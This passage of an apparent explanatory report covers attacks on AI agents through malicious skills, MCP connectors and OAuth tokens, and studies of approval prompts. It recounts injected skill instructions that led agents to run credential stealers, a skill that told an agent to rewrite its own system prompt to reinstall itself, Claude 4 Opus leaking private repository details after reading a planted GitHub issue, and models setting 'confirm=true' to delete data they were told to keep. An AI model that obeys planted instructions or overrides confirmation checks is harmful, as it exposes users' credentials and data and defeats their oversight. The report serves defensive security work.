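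Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages. Many of the skills in the campaign were near-copies with names such as auto-updater-161ks and auto-updater-2yq87. The total therefore reflects how easy it was to publish on ClawHub more than how many people lost data.

Download figures are a slightly closer measure of harm. When Antiy CERT published its analysis, 60 packages from one account were still available and had 14,285 downloads in total, an average of about 240 each. But anyone who downloaded a skill with a fake prerequisite had to install the helper program before the malware could run.

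OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, responded by letting users report skills, and ClawHub began hiding any skill that three different users had reported. Antiy CERT called this necessary but far from sufficient, and recommended automated code analysis and test runs in a sandbox. In May, *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats from skills, noted that some of the 30 or more malicious skills that another group, OpenSourceMalware, had documented in February were still available after the clean-up.

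### The 1.7 million installations on skills.sh

In July 2026, an attacker used harmless skills to build up an audience before adding malicious instructions. The target was skills.sh, a public registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives the following sequence:

- **July 2:** The attacker registers a look-alike web address for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copies its source code to a look-alike GitHub account.
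- **July 5:** Exact copies of Paperclip's own skills appear on skills.sh and start collecting installations.
- **July 11:** The attacker adds a malicious setup file to the skills, which reach number eight on the registry's trending list the same day.
- **August 1:** Zenity's researchers find the skills while gathering material for a conference talk.
- **August 2:** Vercel and GitHub remove them within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

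The main instruction files described ordinary tasks, so someone reading only those would have seen nothing wrong. The harmful command was in a second file, which an agent would open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. That file presented the command as part of the only supported way to install the software. If the agent ran it, the command downloaded a program from the attacker's server, ran it and then deleted it.

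The program could check 127 locations on a Mac or Linux computer, and 108 on Windows, for secrets such as cloud logins, database passwords and the SSH keys used to log in to other machines. It sent whatever it found to the attacker. The agent ran it with access to the user's files, so the program didn't need to exploit a bug.

The same attacker also uploaded two infected packages to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Defenders spotted the first within two hours and the second within one. The malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days.

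#### How many people did it affect?

Zenity Labs got the 1.7 million figure by adding up the install counts of all the skills in the family. Several had nearly 300,000 installs each, and many referred to one another. If people usually installed six of them together, the total would represent about 280,000 installs of the set. Even that could overstate the number of people who installed them, since one person or automated system can install the same skill repeatedly.

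Some installations also date from before July 11, when the skills were still clean. After that date, data could leak only if the agent ran the malicious code. The researchers saw the theft work on their own test systems but do not know how many people it affected. They advise treating a computer as compromised if the malicious code ran on it, and investigating further if someone only installed a skill.

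Removing the skills from the registry didn't remove them from users' computers, so anyone who had installed one had to delete it by hand (The Next Web, *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*). Another skill Zenity found contained instructions for the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill after deletion.

#### A campaign still active in November

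AIR Security reported another campaign on November 26, 2026. Since July, an attacker had been publishing supposedly improved versions of popular coding skills. Each came with a genuine, digitally signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. When the updater ran, it loaded a malicious file from the same folder, and that file installed a password stealer.

According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), 487 public code repositories still contained the malware. Of these, 413 were forks (copies made on GitHub), so the total is not a count of infected computers. But 20 of the repositories belonged to real developers, and the attacker had used a stolen GitHub token to alter them and spread the malware further, which is stronger evidence of harm than a download count.

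Malicious skills are still a small share of the total. The security company ESET analysed about 900,000 skills and classed more than 3,000 (roughly one in 300) as directly malicious and around 25,000 as suspicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). But the risk is uneven. In February, about one in eight skills on ClawHub was malicious, and in July one of the attacker's skills was among the most popular on skills.sh.

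### The Mittwald breach

Mittwald hosts websites, mostly for web agencies, and its customers manage their sites through a control panel called mStudio. The company ran an MCP server that let customers connect an AI assistant to mStudio. In autumn 2026, an attacker used a flaw in this server to read customers' session tokens. A website issues a session token after a user logs in, so someone who steals one can get into the account without the password or the second login step.

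Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published a timeline of the attack in the company's incident report on November 7. According to the summary in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), the attacker first tested the flaw on October 21, then spent several days behaving much like an ordinary customer while registering test accounts and trying simple attacks. On October 27, the attacker opened another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later.

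Mittwald noticed unusual activity on November 4 and switched the MCP server off. The next day, it blocked the affected projects, suspended mStudio logins and brought in outside investigators. By November 6, they had examined 56 compromised projects, and repeated scans had found no others.

Each stolen token gave the attacker all of the customer's rights in mStudio, including access to every project the customer could open. The attacker got into 56 projects, but that count doesn't measure how much they took. Mittwald found no sign that anyone had published customer data, and said it would tell affected customers individually whether the attacker had retrieved files, databases or mailboxes.

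Mittwald cancelled all session tokens, blocked customers' API keys as a precaution and told those affected to replace any passwords stored in their projects. By November 13, it had still not said what the flaw was, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*. The MCP server was still offline, and the company was offering its command-line tool as a substitute. Attackers struck again in the night before November 12, through a flaw in Mittwald's public website rather than the connector.

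Meyer believes the attacker used AI, because only seconds passed between logged steps that would take a person much longer. Martin (2026) notes in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that Mittwald gave no other evidence. An ordinary script can work just as fast, so the claim remains unproven.

According to Mittwald, the attacker stole the tokens from the server, not by tricking a customer's assistant, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented the theft. Customers could have lost access to their projects even if they had given the assistant only harmless tasks.

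### Attacks on other exposed servers

Asana, which makes project-management software, found a bug in its MCP server in June 2025. The bug could have let one customer see another's projects, teams and tasks, according to AuthZed, a vendor of permissions software. This possible exposure is weaker evidence of harm than Mittwald's compromised projects. Like the Mittwald flaw, the bug was in the provider's own system, where customers could not see or fix it.

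Attackers have also exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, software that companies use to route requests to different AI models. Its endpoint for MCP requests could replace a caller's login details with an empty record when it should have refused the request. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on September 2, 2026. It was the first MCP flaw in the catalogue, according to Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026).

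The cloud security company Wiz has used decoy servers (honeypots) to observe attacks on LiteLLM and MCP servers. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists four kinds of activity: running commands on the server, stealing credentials, mining cryptocurrency and injecting prompts. Only prompt injection is specific to AI, since the other three are familiar from attacks on ordinary web servers. An attacker may not care that the target is a connector.

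Decoys have no real customers, so they show what attackers try but not what attackers gain. They also mostly attract people who search the internet for exposed machines, so they would probably miss an attack on a connector inside a company's network. Still, Wiz's results make the earlier findings about missing authentication more worrying, because attackers are looking for such servers.

### How reliable is the evidence?

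Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Koi ends its account of ClawHub with an offer to demonstrate its product, and The Next Web notes that Zenity's advice also promotes the company's scanning tool. These companies have a reason to choose the largest available number and the most alarming interpretation.

Unit 42 writes that a malicious skill, once installed, has "complete control over the agent's identity". That may be true if the agent has no isolation, but not if it runs skills in a well-restricted sandbox.

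There is strong evidence that the attacks happened. Koi and Zenity Labs published the attackers' web addresses and digital fingerprints of their files, which other researchers can check. Antiy CERT analysed its own sample of the Mac malware from ClawHub and found the same unusual identifier, "jhzhhfomng", that Koi had reported. Mittwald disclosed its own breach, and CISA is a government agency with no product to sell.

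Large download counts exaggerate the number of victims, but some victims will never be counted. A password stealer copies credentials without removing them, so its victims may notice nothing. If someone uses a stolen password months later, the victim may not connect the break-in with a skill. Mittwald could count compromised projects because it ran the server and kept logs, but nobody has comparable records for all the personal computers on which people installed malicious skills.

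### Which controls would have helped?

No single control would have stopped all of these attacks. The table compares three kinds of control for four of the incidents.

| Incident | Narrower permissions | Review | Isolation on the user's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postmark connector | No, it needed to send email | Yes, if someone had checked the update | Probably not, because the copies left through Postmark |
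| Fake prerequisites on ClawHub | No, the user ran the malware directly | Yes, the request to install an unknown program was in plain view | Not if the user ran the program outside the sandbox |
| Paperclip skills on skills.sh | Partly, if the computer had held fewer powerful credentials | Only if someone had checked again after July 11 | Yes, by blocking access to credentials and unknown web addresses |
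| Mittwald | Yes, by limiting what each stolen token could do | Possibly, depending on the flaw | No, the attacker broke into Mittwald's server |

Simple publishing checks could have slowed the ClawHub campaign. One account uploaded 354 malicious skills in a day, and a limit on uploads from new accounts would have forced the attacker to work more slowly or use more accounts. But how much a review catches depends on its method. In the November campaign, one malicious skill was still on skills.sh, marked as having passed three security audits.

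Sandboxing the agent would have helped most against the Paperclip skills, because the agent itself ran the harmful command. A sandbox that blocked unknown web addresses would have stopped the download, and one that hid the user's saved credentials would have left the downloaded program little to steal. A sandbox would not have protected someone who followed a ClawHub skill's instructions and pasted a command into their own Terminal.

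At Mittwald, narrower tokens would have reduced the damage but not prevented the break-in. An attacker could not have used a token limited to one project to open the customer's other projects. A read-only token would have prevented changes, but the attacker could still have copied any data it covered. Cornelißen advises customers of other hosts to check whether they can restrict a connector's token to particular projects or to read-only access.

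## Why does each connector need its own permissions, and how are they scoped?

The argument for separate permissions has three steps:

1. Even a well-trained model sometimes follows instructions planted in text that someone else wrote.
2. A connector acts with someone's authority, no matter whose words prompted the request.
3. The token therefore sets the limit on the damage. A well-behaved model makes the worst case less likely, but only narrower access makes it smaller.

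This limit applies whether the cause is a planted instruction, a mistake like the one at PocketOS or a stolen token. A simple formula shows how training and permissions work together:

expected loss = chance that an attack succeeds × damage if it does

If the damage is proportional to the number of records exposed, cutting a connector's reach from 10,000 records to 100 reduces the expected loss as much as making attacks on the model 100 times less likely to succeed. Permissions are also easier to check, since an administrator can look up what a token allows but not the chance that an unfamiliar attack will succeed.

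If each connector has its own permissions, a person can let an assistant change a calendar but only read a mailbox. Access is also easier to withdraw. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, revoking a single token with full access disrupts every task that depends on it.

### Is the user's own access narrow enough?

Companies already decide what each employee can open. If a connector can reach only what its user can, the assistant seems to add no new access.

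That rule is a sensible upper limit, since it stops one employee's assistant from opening another's mailbox. But people rarely use all their access at once. An engineer may be able to open 40 code repositories and need only two this week. The company can tolerate the extra access because the engineer wouldn't publish the contents of the other 38 just to satisfy a stranger who asked for them in a bug report. The company's security depends on that judgement, although no access rule records it. An assistant with the engineer's token lacks that judgement, and it can work through all 40 repositories much faster.

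### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository. The researchers filed one that asked for information about the author's other repositories and said the author did not care about privacy.

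When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, it read the private repositories. It then published details from them in a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could see. The leaked details included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

The server worked as designed, and the attack succeeded because one grant covered both public and private repositories. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* lists a `repo` scope that gives full access to both kinds. GitHub's older "classic" tokens can reach every repository the user can, and may never expire.

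The NSA says a lack of granular controls let "malicious or compromised tools" copy private content into public repositories. But the tools in this demonstration were neither malicious nor compromised, and more than two years earlier GitHub (2022) had already introduced fine-grained tokens, which users can limit to particular repositories and permissions.

Broad permissions were often the easier option. In an April 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer, a speaker named Morrow, whose team helped strengthen GitHub's login system for these connections, said that the tokens people used with the connector were often long-lived and too powerful. Morrow did not think users had chosen this deliberately. It is hard to provide both easy setup and secure storage. Fine-grained tokens also still lack some features of classic ones, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*.

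A token limited to the Pacman repository would have left the attacker with nothing private to steal, but it would also have prevented the assistant from reusing code from the user's private projects. Invariant Labs recommends limiting access to the repositories an agent needs, but says token permissions are rigid. It prefers software that checks each call and allows only one repository per session, and it sells such software.

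GitHub (2025) has since added several controls. Users can enable individual tools instead of whole groups, so someone who needs two tools no longer has to load 27. An optional "lockdown mode" hides issues and comments in public repositories if they were written by people who lack permission to change the code. This removes much of the untrusted text, but a public project may depend on bug reports from strangers. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called a filter like this "interesting but crude" for that reason when it was first proposed. GitHub also removes invisible characters and hidden formatting by default, but this doesn't stop malicious instructions written in visible text.

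### Four layers of permission

GitHub's controls work in different places. Some limit the token, while others limit what the model sees or which tools it can call. A connector in a company typically has four layers of permission:

| Layer | Who sets it | Example | Still limits someone who steals the token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access granted by the outside service | The account holder or the service's administrator | A scope for reading mail, or a read-only database role | Yes |
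| Tools available to the model | The user or the host | `search_notes` but no tool for deleting notes | No |
| The organization's policy | A workspace administrator | Sales staff may use the connector, but only to read | No |
| Approval of a particular action | The user, or a rule in the host | Confirmation before sending a message | No |

A request made through the host succeeds only if every layer allows it. Suppose a mail service grants permission to read and send, and the host offers the model tools for both, but the administrator allows only reading. The assistant can then read mail but not send it.

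The last column matters because the host enforces its own layers only on requests that pass through it. A thief can send a stolen token straight to the service, and so can an agent that finds one on disk, as happened at PocketOS. Only the service's own limits then apply. Hiding a tool therefore does not remove the permission behind it. GitHub (2026) announced that its server would hide any tool that a classic token lacks the scope to use. This reduces clutter and failed calls but does not change what the token can do.

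OpenAI keeps permission layers separate in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, administrators of workspaces for large companies and universities can set plugin installation and app access by role. The outside service's approval, the OAuth scopes and ChatGPT's own action settings are further checks.

For example, before ChatGPT can use some actions in Outlook or Teams, an administrator of the company's Microsoft accounts must grant the permissions. A ChatGPT administrator must also enable the actions, and each user may need to connect or reconnect an account. The two administrators may be different people, so a company can grant OpenAI's software a permission and not use it.

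Withdrawing access also takes more than one step. If a ChatGPT administrator disables new actions, the existing ones stay on. Changing that policy also doesn't cancel the consent given to the outside service. To end a connector's access completely, a company should therefore revoke its permission both at the service and in the host.

ChatGPT can search Google Drive through live requests or through a synced index, which is a separate copy of selected content. OpenAI cautions that restrictions on one may not apply to the other, so an administrator who blocks live access to a folder may leave its contents searchable through the index.

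### How OAuth grants access

An MCP connection that uses OAuth involves three parties besides the user: the client inside the host, the MCP server that holds the data, and an authorization server that signs the user in and issues tokens. Granados explains that the authorization server establishes who the user is and what they have granted, while the MCP server checks the token and applies its own rules.

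Suppose a user connects an assistant to a file store. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the process, which works roughly like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The file store refuses it and replies with directions to its authorization server. It should also name the scope the client needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The client looks up the authorization server's details and identifies itself.
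3. The client generates a secret and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The web address includes the requested scopes, the file store's address and a fingerprint of the secret, but not the secret itself.
4. The user signs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token and reveals the secret to prove that it started the process. Someone who intercepts only the code can't use it.
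6. The client sends the token with every request. The file store must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this file store.

If the user later asks the assistant to save a file, the file store can reject the request and specify the extra scope required, `files:write`. The client then sends the user back to the authorization server to approve it. A connector can therefore start with read access and request more only when a task requires it.

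A token can still grant more access than necessary. If the file store doesn't specify a scope in step 1, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. Under the Model Context Protocol, that list is meant to contain only basic scopes, but if a developer publishes every scope, the client requests full access. The security guidance describes publishing every scope as a common mistake.

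Scopes also tend to accumulate. When a client requests another scope, it should request the earlier ones again so that it doesn't lose them. A connector that once needed write access may therefore keep it for later tasks that only involve reading.

A scope may also be too coarse. `files:read` allows reading without writing, but it can't limit access to particular folders. The MCP server has to enforce those limits itself, and the guidance warns developers not to treat the scopes in a token as sufficient. OpenAI similarly tells plugin developers to enforce scopes on every tool call.

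MCP makes authorization optional, so none of this is mandatory. The OAuth process applies only to servers the host reaches over the web. A local server gets its credentials from the computer it runs on, where a developer may have saved a long-lived token in a settings file.

### Why a token should work at only one server

The client names the file store in step 3 so that the authorization server can bind the token to it. Suppose the user has also connected a calendar. If its operator is dishonest, or someone breaks into its server, the calendar's token should not work at the file store. In June 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) already required clients to name the server.

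Authorization servers may not support the binding, although clients must name the MCP server either way. The MCP server must also check each token, and a careless developer can leave out that check.

An MCP server often has to call another service to do its work, and the easiest way is to forward the token it received from the client. This is called token passthrough, and it breaks the binding between a token and the server it was issued for. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it, so the MCP server must get a separate token for the second service.

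Forwarding a token muddles the second service's records and may lead that service to assume wrongly that the MCP server has already checked the token. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use the token at the others. Someone with a stolen token could also extract data through a server that forwards tokens without checking them.

Developers still have a practical reason to forward tokens, since it spares them a second sign-in. In January 2026, GitHub announced that companies could run a shared copy of its MCP server "with OAuth token forwarding". This would break the rule if GitHub issued the tokens for its general API, because the shared server would be accepting and forwarding tokens meant for another service.

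Binding protects against theft and reuse, but not against prompt injection, because a hijacked assistant sends the right token to the right server.

### What changed in July 2026

The Model Context Protocol's July 28, 2026 revision made signing in safer and removed sessions. Its *Key Changes* (2026) lists several changes to authorization.

One of them addresses the mix-up attack. Suppose a host has connected to a legitimate file store and to a server that an attacker controls. The attacker tries to make the client send the file store's login code to the attacker's authorization server. The secret from step 3 doesn't prevent this, because the client sends it along with the code. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* explains that MCP is particularly exposed because a single client deals with many authorization servers and often discovers them while it is running.

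Clients must now record which authorization server they expect a reply from, and check that it matches the name in the reply before sending the authorization code anywhere. But servers are encouraged, not required, to include their name, and the check gives no protection if an honest server leaves it out. The protocol's maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later version.

Clients must also keep the credentials from each authorization server separate and never use them with another. The revision discourages dynamic client registration, in which Zhou and colleagues found flaws on almost every server they tested. Under its replacement, the client identifies itself with a web address, where the authorization server can read a description of the client. This proves who controls the address, but not which program on the user's computer is making the request. A malicious local program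 can still claim to be a well-known assistant, and the approval page will show that assistant's name.

Removing sessions mainly helps companies run large services. Previously, a client and server opened a session, and the server could store what had happened in it. Now each request is independent, so any of a company's machines can answer it. A server that needs to keep track of something between requests, such as a shopping cart, gives the model a handle, a short identifier that the model passes back in later calls. As the Model Context Protocol announcement points out, requests over the web also carry the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can block a particular tool without reading the whole message.

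Kale (2026), who builds agent systems for companies, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that this moves the work of enforcing security from the protocol to developers. Kale is particularly worried about handles. A handle is plain text in the conversation, so planted instructions might cause the model to reveal it or to use one supplied by an attacker. Kale calls such a handle "a valid credential".

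That is true only of servers that violate the security guidance, which forbids them to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. The guidance also recommends storing each handle under the user's identity, taken from the verified token, and rejecting it if anyone else presents it. An attacker who steals the handle for someone's shopping cart then gets an error when trying to use it.

Kale is right that every developer now has to remember this check, but the burden is not entirely new. In May, two months before the revision, the NSA had already criticized MCP for leaving developers to link sessions to identities. The old session identifiers could also be stolen. Even a correct check will accept a request from a hijacked assistant that presents its own user's handle and token.

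### Company-wide authorization

In the standard process, each employee has to approve each connector. This is tedious, and the security team has no central record of what people have connected. Someone can also accidentally link a personal account to a work tool.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional addition to MCP, moves these decisions to the company's identity provider, the system employees already use to sign in. An administrator decides which groups may use which MCP servers. When an employee signs in to the assistant, the identity provider issues a signed statement of who they are. The client exchanges this statement for an access token from the MCP server's authorization server, and the employee never sees a separate approval page.

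According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code can use it to connect to services such as Asana, Figma and Supabase. Administrators can set policy in one place and get a single record of access decisions.

However, this system can give employees more access than they need. Anthropic advertises that users inherit access through their existing groups and that connectors are ready at first login. An employee who would have connected two services may now have ten, and with them more of the dangerous combinations described earlier. Group membership also reflects what a person's job requires over months rather than what today's task requires. The system is therefore a good way to control who may use a connector, but a company still has to choose narrow scopes for it.

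### A worked example

Suppose an online shop has 50,000 customers and stores 20 pieces of information about each, including their address and order history. A support employee has 30 open tickets, each from a different customer, and uses an assistant with a database connector to help answer them. One of the customers is an attacker, who uses their ticket to tell the assistant to look up every customer and copy their details into a reply. Assume the model obeys.

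In the first version, the developer has given the connector an administrator's credentials. The assistant can read all 50,000 customer records and write them into the ticket, where the attacker can read them. The attacker could also have asked it to mark an order as refunded or delete the customer table. Anyone who steals the credentials can use them until the company changes them.

In the second version, the developer adds four restrictions. The database role can only read. It can open only a view, which is a saved query that works like a table. This view shows five of the 20 fields. Row rules limit the view to customers with a ticket assigned to that employee. The connector uses a token that expires after 15 minutes. The table adds the restrictions one at a time.

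| Connector's access | Information within reach | Changes possible | Useful life of a stolen credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator's credentials | 50,000 × 20 = 1,000,000 items, plus all other tables | Any | Until the company changes it |
| Read-only role | The same | None | The same |
| Limited view | 50,000 × 5 = 250,000 items | None | The same |
| Row rules | 30 × 5 = 150 items | None | The same |
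| Short-lived token | 150 items | None | At most 15 minutes |

As in the Supabase demonstration, read-only access prevents the attacker from getting data out through the ticket. An attacker who has another way to get the data out can obtain up to 150 pieces of information, five of them about the attacker. If the attack works again next month, it could reach a new set of tickets.

The short-lived token helps only against theft, because a hijacked assistant can keep getting new ones as long as the employee is signed in.

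For the row rules to work, the database must take the employee's identity from the verified login. If it takes the identity from a setting or an argument that the model can write, the attacker can use the ticket to instruct the model to enter someone else's name. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a view reads its tables with its owner's rights by default, so the developer has to check that the row rules still apply to queries made through it.

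The tighter version is less useful. The assistant can't count how many customers reported the same fault last month, because it sees only one employee's tickets. It can't look up a customer's closed tickets unless the rules include them, and it can't take over a sick colleague's work until someone reassigns it. The employee has to paste in each reply and issue refunds by hand. Whenever the support team needs another field, a developer has to change the view.

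The shop could restore some of this with separate tools. A reporting tool that returned only totals would answer the question about faults without exposing names. Letting the assistant write replies is riskier, because the attacker could again receive data if the model put the other 29 customers' details into its answer to the attacker's ticket.

To prevent that, the shop could issue a token for one ticket at a time and start each ticket with an empty context. If the assistant had no other connectors, a successful attack would then give the attacker only the five pieces of information the shop holds about the attacker. But the assistant could no longer notice that two customers had the same problem.

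## Do approval prompts protect users?

Permissions limit what an assistant can do, and an approval prompt lets a person refuse a particular action within that limit. In the experiments below, people approved between 24% and 86% of the requests they should have refused. They approved the fewest when the prompt explained the consequences in plain words, and the most when they clicked through a long series of technical commands.

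### How hosts decide when to ask

ChatGPT has up to four permission levels for an app, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything.
- **Allow read actions:** It reads freely but asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** It approves low-risk actions automatically, and may ask about or refuse riskier ones.
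- **Allow all actions:** It takes any supported action without asking.

An action may get extra review if it could affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Examples include sending a message, deleting a record, changing who can see a file, buying something and sharing health data. The standard account-wide menu doesn't include "Allow all actions", but the option may be available in a single app's settings. Members of a company's workspace can't make an approval permanent by choosing "Always allow" in a prompt.

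These settings have changed quickly. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). At that time, ChatGPT showed an approval prompt for every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without an approval prompt.

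Whether Claude asks for approval before using a tool depends on the tool's label in the connector and on the settings of the user, the organization and the conversation. Anthropic tells connector developers that tools labelled read-only can run without a prompt, while tools labelled destructive can require one. An administrator can set a tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and individual users can't override that choice.

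In Michael and Roesner's tests, the "Needs approval" setting did not always lead to a prompt. Claude once created an email draft without asking, and the browser's console showed that it had marked the call `approvalRequired: false`. A draft does little harm, but the setting's name implies that the user will decide. In late October, Anthropic began switching on auto mode, an automated check, by default whenever Pro, Max or Team subscribers start a new session in most of its Claude apps.

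Many other hosts don't require approval by default. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits and found no approval step in the default setup of 32, including 16 of the 25 finished applications. Seven required approval before ordinary calls, including Visual Studio Code and Gemini CLI.

The server could request the user's confirmation instead, but Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step. Some of the rest only require a `confirm` argument, which the model can fill in itself. In one test, models read planted instructions to delete a note that the user wanted to keep. The models tried 169 times, and in 127 of those attempts they set `confirm=true` and deleted the note, although the planted instructions had not mentioned the argument.

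### The server labels its own tools

A host that skips the approval prompt for tools labeled read-only is trusting labels supplied by the server it is supposed to check. A malicious server can label a deletion tool as read-only, and an honest developer can choose the wrong label or omit it.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the labels of 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official MCP registry. 26.0% of the tools had no label, and only 3.1% were labelled as performing a destructive operation. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and labelled all of its own. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no label.

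A server does more harm by wrongly labeling a tool read-only than by wrongly labeling it destructive, because the user may not get a prompt they need. The opposite error only adds an unnecessary prompt. A host can therefore add a prompt based on any server's label, but should remove one based on a label only if it trusts the server.

MCP treats a tool with no label as destructive. Yao and colleagues paired 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications and calculated the share of pairs in which the tool would run without approval. That share would fall from 60.7% under current defaults to 5.4% if hosts followed MCP's rule and asked about every tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive.

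But users would see many more prompts. Among tools that looked risky but turned out to be harmless, the share of pairs requiring user approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The calculation also assumes that servers are honest, so the 5.4% reflects mislabelled tools and does not measure deliberate attacks.

### Do people read the prompts?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because if 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 of them.

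Anthropic's controlled test is stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

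The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its product. Even so, the decline over the session is hard to explain unless people pay less attention as prompts accumulate.

Many developers admit that they don't read approval prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In a smaller study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) found that only three read prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

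People without a software background did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user requested. One group approved or denied every action. A second saw only ten actions picked out by a model, including all seven unrequested ones. A third set its own rules in advance.

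| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model chose what to ask about | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The third group could set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Setting rules therefore postponed most decisions without making people stricter. Recruitment for this group continued after random assignment ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

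Yan's participants probably caught more than Anthropic's testers because they read short descriptions in everyday language and had only 18 decisions to make. Some of the unrequested actions were also fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. The second group saw far fewer prompts than the first but did no better, which suggests that reducing prompts may not help much in a short session.

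Technical prompts can be impossible to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review played a part in 105. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

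*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in older research, few phone users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown at installation, and that how well browser warnings worked depended strongly on their design. Agents pose a harder problem because a phone permission covers a fixed resource such as the camera, while an agent chooses new actions as it works.

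### Consent at installation and consent for each action

People who approve an extension at installation accept future actions that they can't yet see. Approval for each action comes later, when the host has the model's choice of tool and the data to be sent.

*From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* (Cherny, December 2025) demonstrated the weakness of one-time consent. Cherny, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, added a function called `post_save` to Anthropic's open-source skill for making animated GIFs. The function appeared to tidy up the finished image, but could download and run a script from the internet.

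In a controlled test, the script installed the MedusaLocker ransomware, which encrypted the machine's files. The user had approved the skill once, and Claude showed no further prompt for the download or the encryption. Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025) adds that Claude had reviewed the skill's visible code but could not see the code the skill downloaded later.

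Anthropic replied that skills are designed to run code, that Claude warns users before running one, and that users are responsible for choosing skills they trust. Cherny agrees that skills need to run code, but objects that one approval gave this skill lasting permission to change files, open network connections and run more code. An attacker would still have to persuade someone to install the altered skill, and the ClawHub and skills.sh campaigns later showed that this was possible.

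Asking the user for approval before each tool call would not have solved the problem by itself. The host can inspect the command that starts a script, but not necessarily what the script does next. Prompting for each file access or network connection would require controls in the operating system or a sandbox.

"Always allow" also turns consent for one action into lasting consent. In an example from Li, Khabra and colleagues, a user approves a file-search tool while an assistant looks for prices in a sales folder. The assistant can later use the same tool to search the user's whole home directory, because the host saves the tool's name but not the folder. Anthropic's Chrome extension similarly lets users approve a single action or all actions on a website, although Anthropic requires approval for every action on some sites.

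### What the alternatives give up

#### Asking only about irreversible or outbound actions

This removes the many prompts for reading and searching. But by the time the first prompt appears, the assistant may have read both private data and hostile text, so the user's protection depends on that one decision. Opening a web page would also have to count as an outbound action, because the address can carry data.

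The host must also know which actions are risky. Yan built a system that used a language model to classify tools by action, based on their names, descriptions and input formats. In a simulation where the user had banned a category of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

#### Showing exactly what will happen

Hossain and colleagues tested how much detail in a prompt helps. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four kinds of prompt. Together they made 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

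| Prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
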